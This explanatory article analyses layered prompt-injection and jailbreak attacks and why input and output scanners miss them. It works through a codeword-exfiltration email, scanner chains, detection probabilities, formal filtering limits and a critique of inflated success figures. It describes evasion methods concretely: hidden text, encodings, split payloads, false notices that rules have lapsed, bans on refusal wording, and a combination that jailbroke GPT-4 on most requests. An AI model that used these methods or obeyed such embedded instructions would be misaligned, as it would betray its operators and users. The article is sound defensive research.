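# Prompt attacks that combine several evasion techniques, and why scanners miss them

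## What a layered prompt attack is and how prompts are screened

A layered prompt attack is an attempt to subvert a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and writing assistants, with a single input that combines two or more evasion techniques. The attacker might set a forbidden request inside a friendly story, add a plea for help, contradict the model's existing instructions, and disguise the request so that a filter will not recognise it. Attackers also use each of these techniques alone. They combine them because many companies place scanners, separate programs that check text, before and after the model. A technique that works on the model may still set off a scanner, so the attacker adds others to avoid detection, which may have no effect on the model by themselves.

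Many of these attacks are forms of prompt injection. In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, again put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications. OWASP (2026) says the list is based on thousands of real-world AI security incidents. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that relatively few recorded incidents involve prompt injection, so its rank owes much to practitioners' judgement.

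### One stream of text

A company might build an email assistant on a general-purpose model. The developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, which tell the model to help the user with their email, keep to that subject, and never reveal a certain codeword included in those instructions. The codeword is a harmless stand-in for whatever a real attacker would want. The user types a message, such as a request to summarise the morning's emails, and the software fetches them. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, represents the result as a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is the data, which can include emails, web pages, retrieved documents, and the output of other software. The model should follow s and u, and treat d only as material to work on.

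Nothing inside the model enforces that division. The software joins the parts into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. A programmer can pass a value to a database so that the engine can never run it as a command, but language models have no equivalent. Developers do train models to rank sources, with the system prompt above the user and the user above any outside document, which should carry no authority. This training makes models likely to respect the ranking but doesn't guarantee that they will.

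### Jailbreaks and injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. A prompt injection replaces the task set by the developer or user with the attacker's. The injection is direct when the attacker types it as the user, and indirect when it arrives in a web page, email or file. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The ATLAS entry *Indirect* notes that the victim may also be the person using the assistant, who doesn't know the text is there.

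Jailbreaks and injections overlap, but neither category contains the other. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its target, the model's own safety training, and an injection by its method, overriding somebody's instructions. Making a translation tool write code breaks only the application's rules, so it is an injection but not a jailbreak. Asking a forbidden question of a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there are no instructions to override. By these definitions, the codeword attack is an injection, since no safety training forbids saying an arbitrary word.

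Sources define "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. An older OWASP text, *LLM01*, treats direct injection and jailbreaking as the same thing. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classes jailbreaks as one kind of "direct prompting attack". OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves "prompt injection" for text from a third party, which excludes anything the user writes. The survey *SoK* (Hong, Feng and colleagues, 2025) counts any prompt that breaks a model's guardrails or its ranking of instructions as a jailbreak prompt. One paper's success figure for "jailbreaks" can therefore include attacks that another paper would exclude.

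An attack text usually has two parts. The payload is the attacker's request, in this case for the codeword. The cover is the surrounding story, conversation or appeal that makes the payload look ordinary or justified.

### Four families of technique

Conversational or fictional cover places the request in a different situation, such as a role for the model to play, a hypothetical, a game or a story. The scanner then inspects what looks like ordinary chat or storytelling. Damianakis and Psounis argue that how readily a model complies depends partly on the assistant scenario in which developers trained it, and that a fictional frame replaces that scenario with another.

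Emotional and social pressure supplies a reason to comply without changing the situation, such as distress, urgency, flattery, a threat, or a claim to be the boss. In *AttackEval*, a single-author test of 250 injection prompts against simulated filters, Wang (2026) attributes the effect to training that rewards helpfulness, which an appeal for help can exploit. That explanation is plausible, but the test measured filters, so it provides no direct evidence for it. It is easier to accept the observation that a distressed message is grammatical, everyday prose, so a filter that looks for oddities has nothing to find.

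Attacks that use confusing or conflicting instructions target how the model ranks commands. An attacker may state that earlier rules no longer apply, or claim that the assigned task is finished and a new one has begun. They may also imitate the format of the system's own messages so that their words appear to come from the developer, dictate how the answer must begin, or forbid the model to refuse. The crudest of these attacks rely on stock phrases, so they are the easiest to list and block.

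Obfuscation disguises an attack's text by hiding or encoding it. *Breaking to Build* (Hill, Parla and colleagues, 2025), a survey of prompt-based attacks, describes small misspellings that defeat exact keyword matches, translation into another language, and payloads split into innocent-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. MITRE's ATLAS entry *LLM Prompt Obfuscation* covers text in tiny type or the background colour, hidden web page elements, instructions placed in an image's pixels or a file's metadata, and simple encodings. According to the entry, the purpose is to avoid detection by humans, guardrails or other mechanisms.

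Hiding a prompt from a person takes different tricks than hiding it from a scanner, but the ATLAS entry puts both under one heading. White text on a white background is invisible to the person who opens the email, but a scanner that receives the raw text processes it like any other sentence. Anyone can see encoded text, but it is hard to tell what it means. Damianakis and Psounis therefore count encoded text as obfuscation and treat white-on-white text as a matter of delivery. They still count invisible characters as obfuscation when those characters reach the model's input.

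### The codeword attack, assembled

Suppose an outsider sends the email assistant's user a message whose cover is a chatty note about a word quiz the writer is preparing for a colleague's leaving party. The writer sounds frantic because the quiz is tonight and she will be blamed if it falls through. Further down, a passage addressed to whatever software is handling the mail claims that the confidentiality rules have lapsed. The payload is a request to include the codeword in the reply, disguised as one of the quiz puzzles so that the word "codeword" never appears.

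The layers support one another. Disguising the payload may hide it from a word filter, but it gives the model no reason to act on it, so the frantic organiser is there to supply one. The false notice about confidentiality is meant to undermine the developer's rule, and the quiz is meant to explain why a friendly email contains a strange string. The combination can also fail. Each added layer gives a scanner something else to catch, and a model that has to decode a puzzle, follow a story and reconcile two sets of rules may lose track of what it was asked to do.

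Most attacks in public collections are plainer. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks according to which of six construction mechanisms they used. These mechanisms subdivide the families above. The median template used two mechanisms, and 77% used one or two. Nearly all the templates contain an outright command, which counts as one mechanism, so the typical template is a command plus one form of disguise or persuasion. These figures partly reflect what benchmark builders chose to write, and a single benchmark supplied 2,000 of the templates.

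### The checks, in order

Hong and colleagues sort defences by whether they act at the model's input, inside the model, or at its output. An operator can chain several, usually starting with those that need the least compute.

A keyword list compares the input with banned words and phrases. Wang's weakest filter is a keyword list that blocks common phrases for cancelling instructions. It is fast and easy to audit. David C warns against relying on such lists because an attacker can rephrase in endless ways.

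A pattern or anomaly check inspects the form of the text. Wang's second filter adds rules for stock role-play phrases, unusual characters, strings that resemble encoded data, and text that strays from the subject of email. Other checks of this type measure perplexity, which is how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model, so gibberish scores high.

A trained classifier is a model, usually a small one, that has learned from labelled examples of attacks and harmless prompts. It gives each message a score for how closely it resembles the attacks in its training data, and the operator decides how high a score should block the message. Damianakis and Psounis note that such detectors often handle only plain English.

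Next, a second language model acts as judge. It receives the input and a question, such as whether the text tries to divert an email assistant from its work. Wang's strongest filter also checks intent, and flags tasks unrelated to email, manipulative language, fictional framing and instructions embedded in data formats. Unlike a word list, a judge can weigh meaning, but because it processes the attacker's text, the attack can influence it too.

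The model's own safety training is part of the model, so it is not a scanner. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to rank instructions by source, and only the ranking protects the codeword. An output check inspects the reply before anyone receives it and does not need to analyze the attack. For the email assistant, it only needs to search the reply for the codeword.

| Check | What in the codeword email can set it off | What it is likely to miss |
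|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | The false notice, if it uses a stock phrase | The story, the plea and the disguised payload |
| Pattern or anomaly check | The strange string in the quiz | The story and the plea, which are normal prose |
| Trained classifier | Any layer that resembles its training examples | Unfamiliar wording or disguise |
| Judge model | The false notice, or the odd fit between a party and an appeal to software | The payload, unless the judge decodes it |
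| Safety training | The clash between the email and the developer's rule | Nothing is out of its reach, but it can give way |
| Output check | The codeword in the reply | The codeword in altered form |

Real systems also use checks outside this sequence. LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant, used prompt classifiers and a judge model. It also used spotlighting, which marks outside text so the model can tell it apart, and a task drift detector, a type of check that can use a model's internal activity instead of the words.

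The labelling procedure of Damianakis and Psounis first decodes any hidden text, because all the other tests have to work on the decoded instruction. A scanning chain without this step applies its lists and classifiers to the encoded text, while the model may recover its meaning. This mismatch is known as the representation gap.

### Attacks spread over many turns

A layered prompt puts the whole attack into one input, while other attacks unfold over a conversation. NIST describes Crescendo, for example, as starting with seemingly benign prompts and adapting to the replies until it reaches a jailbreak. A scanner that examines one message at a time never examines the whole of such an attack at once. With a layered prompt, it has every part but must interpret them together. Detecting a gradual attack therefore calls for memory of the conversation and data on whole dialogues, such as those that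 *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) collected in Italian and annotated for jailbreak detection.

The literature does not always clearly separate layered prompts from multi-turn attacks. Wang's category for split payloads covers fragments within one prompt and fragments spread across several turns. Damianakis and Psounis treat the sequence of turns as a matter of delivery and label each turn separately, so a layered prompt can be one turn in a longer conversation.

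### Passing the scanner and moving the model

The pass rate is the share of attack prompts that a scanner lets through. The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts after which the model does what the attacker wanted. Suppose an attacker sends 100 versions of the codeword email. The scanners let 60 through, and the assistant reveals the codeword in 3 cases, so the pass rate is 60% and the attack success rate is 3%. A second company's scanners let only 4 of the 100 through, but its model reveals the codeword all 4 times. Its pass rate and attack success rate are both 4%, so the attack succeeds slightly more often there despite the much lower pass rate.

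With input scanners in place, and no later check on the reply, the quantities obey a simple relation:

attack success rate = pass rate × share of passed prompts that the model obeys

Multiplying by a last term taken from a test of the model without scanners can be badly misleading, because the prompts that get past the scanners are not a random sample. For example, a heavy disguise may get a prompt past every scanner but also leave the model unable to work out the request.

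Some papers report a pass rate under the name "attack success rate". Wang, for example, defines attack success rate as the share of prompts that reach the model unfiltered. All ten of the study's attack categories therefore score 100% when no filter is switched on. That score doesn't measure how the model responded or how many prompts subverted it.

A pass rate also means little without the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that a scanner flags. Blocking every email would bring the pass rate to zero, but it would also block the harmless ones. Wang notes that a scanner could catch a good deal of obfuscation by treating all heavily encoded text as suspect, but people have legitimate reasons to send encoded data. Genuine emails also contain quizzes, deadlines and urgent messages from organisers, so flagging those features would cause false positives too.

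## Theoretical reasons why single-signal checks fail

A single-signal check measures one property of a prompt, such as the presence of a banned phrase or an improbable string of characters, and blocks the prompt if that property crosses a threshold. An operator can run several of these checks in a row, each making its own decision. Other things being equal, layering techniques makes a prompt more likely to be caught, because each added technique gives the checks something more to detect. Layering helps the attacker only under certain conditions, and there are four main arguments that real scanners meet them. The scanner may not recover the meaning that the model recovers, it may have too little computing power to do so, it may score several weak signals separately instead of combining them, or the text disguising the attack may be indistinguishable from honest writing.

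### Checks in series

Suppose a prompt has to clear every check in a chain. If the checks err independently, so that passing one makes a prompt neither more nor less likely to pass the next, the overall pass rate is the product of the separate rates:

pass rate = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose the first check passes a bare request for the email assistant's codeword half the time. The attacker then adds a story and a plea. A second check looks for fictional framing and passes the story at a rate of 0.7, and a third looks for emotional pressure and passes the plea at 0.8. If the story and plea completely hide the request from the first check, the prompt passes all three checks at a rate of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, slightly more often than the bare request. If they don't hide it at all, the rate is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28, so adding them nearly halves the attacker's chance of getting through.

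Let p be the pass rate of the bare payload, p′ its pass rate once it has a cover, and C the product of the covers' own pass rates. Layering raises the pass rate when:

C × p′ > p

In the example, C is 0.56, so p′ must exceed 0.89. Covers that raise the payload's pass rate from 0.5 to 0.8 leave the attacker worse off, at 0.45 overall. The condition is much easier to meet when the scanner catches most bare payloads, which gives attackers more incentive to layer. If only 5% of bare payloads pass, the same two covers help the attacker as soon as p′ exceeds 0.09.

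An attack succeeds only if the prompt gets through and the model then obeys it. If m is the share of passed bare payloads that the model obeys, and m′ the share of passed layered prompts, layering raises the attack success rate when C × p′ × m′ > p × m. Suppose the model obeys 10% of the bare payloads that reach it, for a success rate of 5%. Covers that hide nothing cut the pass rate to 0.28, but they still raise the success rate if the model obeys more than 18% of the layered prompts that get through. Even covers that hide the payload completely lower the success rate if they confuse the model so much that it obeys fewer than 9% of those prompts.

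In practice, checks rarely make independent errors. If two checks each miss half of all attacks, together they miss a quarter when their errors are independent, but half when they miss the same attacks. A single disguise can cause this overlap, since text that a keyword list cannot match may also be unfamiliar to a trained classifier. Multiplying miss rates from separate scanner tests can therefore make a chain of scanners look stronger than it is.

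### The representation gap

A disguise raises p′ by exploiting the representation gap between scanner and model. A keyword list has the widest gap because it doesn't represent meaning at all. *RIPA* (2026), a study of injection attacks on robots controlled by a language model, includes a plain-English order to change destination that passed a keyword filter because its verb was not on the list.

A scanner can also fail because it receives the text differently from the model it protects. Guard models, language models that screen prompts, often accept less text at once. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) examines attacks in which the guard checks a long prompt piece by piece while the main model receives all of it. Each piece can look harmless on its own.

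The argument has a limit, because the model must still recover the payload. Three of the inputs in *RIPA* passed the filter but failed to redirect the robot. In one case the disguise garbled the order, and the model kept to the original destination in all 30 trials. *Prompt Overflow* describes the same trade-off for requests split into pieces. Smaller pieces make the request harder to detect, but eventually the model can't reassemble it. A disguise is therefore useful only if the model can decode it and the scanner can't. Operators can reduce the number of disguises that work by decoding text before they scan it, but only for disguises they have anticipated.

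### The scanner's smaller computing budget

A scanner might be able to uncover a disguised request but lack the time. Operators want scanners to be fast and cheap because they run them on every prompt, including harmless ones. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, add that a filter as powerful as the model would defeat its own purpose, since the operator could use it in place of the model and would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe. When the scanner is less powerful than the model, an attacker can disguise a request so that uncovering it takes more work than the scanner can do.

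*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 guard models on requests hidden in this way. Only DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, detected them reliably, and it took up to 70 times as long as fast classifiers.

However, an operator doesn't have to use the same amount of compute on every prompt. If a lightweight check sends 2% of prompts to a judge that uses 70 times as much compute, the average per prompt rises to 2.4 times that of the lightweight check alone, which may be acceptable. Choosing the right 2% is difficult because a cover is meant to make the prompt look ordinary. The argument is also weaker for output checks, because if the model decodes the prompt and replies in plain text, the output check doesn't have to repeat the decoding.

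### Weak signals below separate thresholds

A chain of checks can miss a layered prompt even when each check detects its own signal correctly. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and an operator blocks any prompt with at least a 1% probability of being one. The signals are a fictional frame, an urgent plea and a strange string of characters, each four times as common in attacks as in harmless prompts.

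Before the scanner inspects anything, the odds of an attack are 1 to 999. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies these odds by 4 when one signal is present, giving 4 to 999, or a probability of 0.4%. Three separate checks that each detect one signal will each compute 0.4% and pass the prompt. Joint scoring combines the three signals before deciding. If the signals are independent, it multiplies the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, giving 64 to 999, or 6%, and the scanner blocks the prompt.

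Correlation between the signals can change this result in either direction. Suppose each signal appears in 40% of attacks and 10% of harmless prompts. The probability of an attack when all three are present depends on how often they occur together:

| How the signals occur | Attacks with all three | Harmless prompts with all three | Ratio | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently in both groups | 6.4% | 0.1% | 64 | 6% |
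| Always together in both groups | 40% | 10% | 4 | 0.4% |
| Always together in attacks, independently in harmless prompts | 40% | 0.1% | 400 | 29% |

When the signals always occur together, the second and third add no information. A scanner that multiplied them anyway would report 6% when the true figure was 0.4%. This is a realistic danger because people in trouble often tell a story and plead for help in the same message. In the last row, attackers bundle techniques that harmless users rarely combine, so the combination is much stronger evidence than its parts suggest. Whether layering exposes or conceals an attack therefore depends partly on what harmless users write.

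Joint scoring doesn't remove the problem that attacks are rare. If a scanner blocks prompts with a joint score of 6%, about 94 of every 100 it blocks are harmless. It takes five independent signals of this strength to make an attack slightly more likely than not. A joint score of 6% is a better reason to send a prompt to a more resource-intensive check than to block it.

Some detectors flag harmless text more often when it contains more suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several guard models on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. One guard, Granite, wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. The 1.77% represents only two prompts, so the size of the increase is uncertain. LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, flagged none, so this kind of error is avoidable.

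The form of a prompt can have a similar effect. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested classifiers on harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. One classifier flagged 59% of those with role-play or instruction-like structure and 25% of those without. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke errors, so the rates would be lower in ordinary traffic. A different threshold would not have fixed the problem, because about 32% of the full set of difficult harmless prompts scored 0.9 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1, in the same range as attacks.

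### The cost of more checks

To catch missed signals, an operator can add more checks and block a prompt if any check flags it. If five independent checks each flag 1% of harmless prompts, 0.99⁵ ≈ 95.1% of harmless prompts pass all five, so the chain blocks the other 4.9%.

Suppose each check also catches 30% of attacks. One check produces about 10 false alarms per 1,000 prompts, and roughly one flagged prompt in 34 is an attack. The five together catch 83% of attacks but produce about 49 false alarms, so only one flagged prompt in 60 is an attack. To bring the total false positive rate back to 1%, the operator would have to limit each check's rate to about 0.2%. Each check would then require a stronger signal before flagging a prompt, so more weak signals would get through.

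These figures also assume that the checks are independent. If five checks all flagged the same harmless prompts, they would flag only 1% in total, but checks that similar would probably miss many of the same attacks. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 5.7% for a defence with several layers, or about one in 18 legitimate retrievals. This rate is of the same order as the 4.9% figure, though the close match is a coincidence. Most of these false positives involved legitimate text that resembled instructions, such as technical documentation.

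This problem is hard to see in test sets that contain many attacks. Shire and Kim calculated how often an alarm from their best classifier would be correct. If one prompt in ten were an attack, 89% of alarms would be correct, but if one in 1,000 were an attack, only 7% would be. The classifier flagged about 1.3% of ordinary harmless prompts, so at the lower attack rate it would raise about 13 false alarms for every attack.

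This is why *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) treats the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate as the figure that matters in deployment. *PromptShield* (2025) tested PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta. At its default threshold, PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs. A stricter threshold cut false positives to 1.0%, but PromptGuard then caught only 12.8% of attacks. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested detectors on a mixture that differed from familiar data, and they caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

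Shire and Kim's best classifier caught 98.4% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate when the test prompts resembled its training data, so low catch rates are not inevitable. Much of the weakness in the other results may come from unfamiliar text. Layered prompts could evade such a classifier more often than plain ones, since attackers can keep producing combinations absent from its training data.

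### Persuasion that reads like honest text

An attacker's plea for help can be word for word the same as an honest colleague's. If attackers' cover messages match honest messages exactly, both in wording and in how often each wording appears, a scanner that inspects only the text will flag both groups at the same rate. A scanner with a 1% false positive rate will therefore pass 99% of the cover messages.

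In the series model, this means that a layer of persuasion adds very little risk of detection. Three covers that each pass at 0.99 have a combined pass rate of 0.97, so they raise the overall pass rate if they make the payload even slightly harder to detect. Wang's observation that distressed messages are everyday prose fits this argument, as does OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to social engineering. The scanner would have to verify whether the plea is true, which it can't do from the text. For the codeword email, it would have to verify whether there is a leaving party and who sent the message.

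The argument applies to the cover story, but the payload must still contain a request. An honest party organiser has no reason to want the assistant's confidential codeword, so a check on the requested action doesn't need to establish whether the party is real. Text alone is much less useful when the attacker wants something that honest people also request, such as a copy of a document. The operator then needs outside information, such as the sender's identity and permissions. Attackers also imitate honest messages imperfectly, which leaves scanners with some evidence, and a plea that passes the scanner may have no effect on the model.

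### Two failures of safety training

The arguments so far concern scanners. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two failures of safety training that could explain why a model obeys a prompt that reaches it.

They called the first competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. For example, an attacker may dictate an agreeable opening for the reply. The model tends to comply because that instruction is harmless in itself, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation. They tested this explanation by varying the instructions. On GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, dictating an agreeable opening succeeded on 22% of harmful requests, while dictating a neutral greeting succeeded on 6%. Rules against the usual wording of refusals succeeded on 25%,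 and reversing those rules reduced the figure to zero.

The second failure is mismatched generalisation. A model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training, so the model may be able to process a request in a form it was never trained to refuse. Encoded text is the paper's main example. The same reasoning plausibly applies to a trained classifier, because its training examples of attacks also cover a limited range.

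The two failures can reinforce each other. A dictated opening makes refusal less likely, while an encoding puts the request outside the range of the model's safety training, so fixing one leaves the other in place. Ten techniques also make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, so a developer who trains against each technique alone may have covered few of the combinations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that techniques a model resists individually may succeed together because the combination lies beyond its safety training.

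Wei and colleagues tested combinations on 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety tests, and labelled the replies by hand. The models included GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The table gives the share of requests that received an on-topic answer:

| Technique | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictated opening | 22% | 0% |
| Ban on refusal wording | 25% | 16% |
| Encoding | 34% | 38% |
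| All three | 56% | 66% |
| All three, with style rules | 69% | 84% |
| The same, with a content frame and format rules | 94% | 81% |

The combination of three techniques worked better than any one of them alone on both models, but the size of this synergy is less clear. If the techniques succeeded independently, trying each one separately would succeed at least once on about 61% of requests for GPT-4 and 48% for Claude. The combination beat that estimate on Claude but not on GPT-4. The last addition helped greatly on GPT-4 but not on Claude, where the success rate fell from 84% to 81%, a difference of one request. On a further 317 requests, the largest combination succeeded on 93% for GPT-4 and 87% for Claude.

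Combinations did not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model. Encoding helped against stronger models, but here it interfered with the attack because the model could not decode the requests, and 91% of its replies to them were unclear. Claude refused every role-play attack, apparently because of targeted training, but it also refused a harmless request in the same format. At least one of the other techniques succeeded on each of the 32 requests.

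All three models are long out of date, and the study measured how often they refused, not how often prompts got past a separate scanner. It also counted any on-topic answer as a success, regardless of quality. The examples from Wei and colleagues support but do not prove their conclusion that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter cannot flag a request it cannot decode.

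### Formal limits on filtering

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) tried to prove that filters that block text according to its meaning must fail. Their first result relies on Rice's theorem, which establishes that no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs or none have that property. Language models can write programs, so no filter can correctly classify every program by what it does. The theorem assumes unlimited memory and inputs of any length. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real systems have neither, so the result does not strictly apply to them.

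Their second result accounts for limits on length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, and that the user may know how to reverse a transformation unknown to the filter. It also requires the filter to treat a disguised forbidden text as forbidden whenever the recipient can undo the disguise. For any output that the filter permits, some reversible transformation turns a forbidden text into exactly that output, so the filter cannot rule out that the output is a forbidden text in disguise. A consistent filter must therefore permit everything or nothing.

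This conclusion depends on blocking any text that might have a disguised meaning. "The meeting is at noon" could be code for anything, but it almost never is, and a practical scanner can take that into account. The proof also covers only the model's output, and Glukhov and colleagues state that it does not establish the same impossibility for input filters.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) specifies more exactly when perfect filtering is possible. A perfect filter blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce any finite string, such a filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether each string is forbidden. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a rule against all programs that would ever perform a harmful action does not. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter always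 exists in principle but may be impractical to find or run.

The theorem also sets no minimum average error. For a rule that no algorithm can decide, every filter misclassifies infinitely many strings, but those strings might almost never occur. Attackers can search for them, so a low average error in ordinary use does not guarantee protection against attacks. Amer and colleagues extend the result to messages that cause harm through a recipient, but only for an imaginary recipient that carries out every encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They warn that this extension is not a theorem about persuasion.

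Ball and colleagues proved a different kind of result, which depends on how much computation the filter can do. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of step-by-step computation to solve, even with many processors. Writing an ordinary prompt involves many arbitrary choices, such as which of several suitable words to use. The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction using such a puzzle and makes those choices according to the encrypted data, so the prompt still looks ordinary. The model recovers the data from the choices, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

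The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide the data. It also uses a model built to find and solve the puzzles. The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but not that any commercial model is one. Ball and colleagues accept that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but argue that cryptographic weaknesses that once seemed artificial have led to real attacks. The theorem rules out a guarantee that a fast filter will work for every model, but it does not estimate how many layered prompts a particular scanner will miss.

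A companion theorem covers output filters, including those that run for longer than the model. It assumes that harm is hard to recognise, as it might be in a complex business plan with a hidden discriminatory effect. Ball and colleagues note that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. This is the case for an output check that searches for the codeword in plain text.

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) combine limits on filters with a limit on safety training. They assume that training makes harmful outputs less likely but never impossible, and that a filter can query the model only a fixed number of times per prompt. They claim that every such filter leaves some positive rate of harmful output.

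The paper only sketches its proofs. Its main claim can hold only if the filter must also remain useful, because a filter that answered every prompt with the same refusal would need no queries and release no harmful output. One of the supporting bounds also shrinks as the number of queries grows, so it sets a minimum only for a fixed number of queries.

Dutt and colleagues had filters choose the safest of several candidate replies. With the simplest filter, a small Llama model's rate of harmful replies fell from 42% with one query to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. A much larger Nemotron model's rate fell from 24% to 12% and then 9%. The researchers interpret these results as a plateau above zero, but the larger model's rate was still falling at the last step. Keyword-based rules decided which replies counted as harmful, so some of the remaining harmful replies may have been mislabelled.

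## Controlled tests of scanners

Researchers test a scanner by sending it a fixed set of prompts and counting how many it lets through. In *AttackEval*, Wang used a formula that includes an assumed bonus to calculate that obfuscation combined with an emotional appeal gets past a strict filter 97.6% of the time. Tests of combined prompts on real scanners have had mixed results, and extra techniques sometimes made the attack easier to catch.

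### Ten kinds of attack against three filters

Wang's preprint, from April 2026, covers ten categories of attack, with 25 handwritten prompts in each. The target is a simulated assistant that should only answer questions about email. Tier 1 of its defences is a keyword list, tier 2 adds checks on the form of the text, and tier 3 adds rules meant to detect what the sender wants. The table gives the share of prompts that each tier let through:

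| Category | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | 84% | 72% | 76% |
| Payload split into fragments | 64% | 52% | 52% |
| Flattery and promised rewards | 64% | 52% | 48% |
| Emotional appeal | 56% | 56% | 44% |
| False claim that the task is finished | 52% | 36% | 32% |
| Threats | 48% | 48% | 32% |
| Fictional framing | 64% | 36% | 28% |
| Direct order to drop earlier instructions | 36% | 24% | 24% |
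| Instructions wrapped in a data format | 24% | 24% | 16% |
| Role impersonation | 68% | 28% | 12% |

Wang attributes the success of obfuscation to the representation gap, and the success of emotional appeals to their everyday wording. Tier 2 let through the same number of emotional appeals as tier 1, and their pass rate fell only when tier 3 added rules for manipulative language. Role impersonation did well against the keyword list, but the later tiers recognise the few phrases that attackers tend to use to assign a role.

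These explanations fit the numbers, but the simulation is a weak test of them because a filter with a rule for role-play phrases will catch prompts that use those phrases. Results for rule-based filters also depend heavily on who wrote the rules and the prompts. Wang's keyword list stopped 44% of the attacks, while the list of keywords and patterns that Shire and Kim wrote for their own benchmark caught 3.5% of the attacks in the benchmark's main test set.

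The samples are small too. The 76% for obfuscation is 19 of 25 prompts, which is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 89%. For emotional appeals, the range is 27% to 63%. Obfuscation clearly did better than role impersonation, but the order of the categories in between could easily change with new prompts.

Tier 3 let through 19 obfuscated prompts, one more than tier 2. According to the paper, tier 3 keeps all of tier 2's checks and adds more, so it should block every prompt that tier 2 blocks. Wang attributes the increase to tier 3's reliance on meaning, which it can't extract from encoded text. That could explain why tier 3 didn't improve on tier 2, but not why it did worse. One prompt makes little difference to the ranking, but it suggests that the filters don't work quite as described.

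Wang's test set also contains no harmless emails, so it gives no false positive rates.

### Where the 97.6% comes from

Wang estimated the pass rate of each pair of techniques with this formula:

combined pass rate = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B) + bonus

P(A) and P(B) are the pass rates of the two techniques on their own. For obfuscation and emotional appeals at tier 3, the terms before the bonus give 0.76 + 0.44 − 0.334 = 0.866. The "synergy bonus" adds the remaining 0.11. Wang varies this bonus from 0.04 to 0.14, with larger values for techniques that work less alike, but gives no data to support the values.

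Without the bonus, the formula gives the chance that at least one of two independent attempts gets through, as when an attacker sends an obfuscated prompt and then a separate emotional one. But when one prompt uses both techniques, a filter that flags either of them blocks the whole prompt. If each technique has to pass its own independent check, the rate is 0.76 × 0.44 = 0.33, so adding an emotional appeal would more than halve an obfuscated prompt's chance of getting through.

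The 33% isn't a measurement either. If the filter treats each layer as it did before, the true rate could be from 20% to 44%, depending on how often it would catch the same prompts for both layers. The rate could also exceed 44%, because Wang's emotional prompts contained requests in plain text, and the filter may have caught some of them for the request rather than the plea. Obfuscation might then hide what the filter had caught. Measuring the true rate would require running the combined prompts through the filter. Wang describes how to wrap one attack in a template from another, but the rates reported for the pairs come from the formula.

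The formula also builds in the conclusion that combinations are powerful. Even without the bonus, its result is never lower than the pass rate of the better technique, so it can't show one technique weakening another. The largest permitted bonus gives obfuscation plus payload splitting an impossible pass rate of 102%. Which pair ranks first also depends on the choice of bonus. Without it, obfuscation does best with payload splitting, at 88.5%, followed by flattery at 87.5% and emotional appeals at 86.6%.

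Promptfoo's *Multi-Strategy Prompt Evasion*, an entry in a catalogue of vulnerabilities, nevertheless gives 97.6% as the combination's success rate and claims that attackers can reliably override an assistant's instructions this way. The same entry lists no tested models, calls its own example theoretical and notes that nobody has independently verified the findings.

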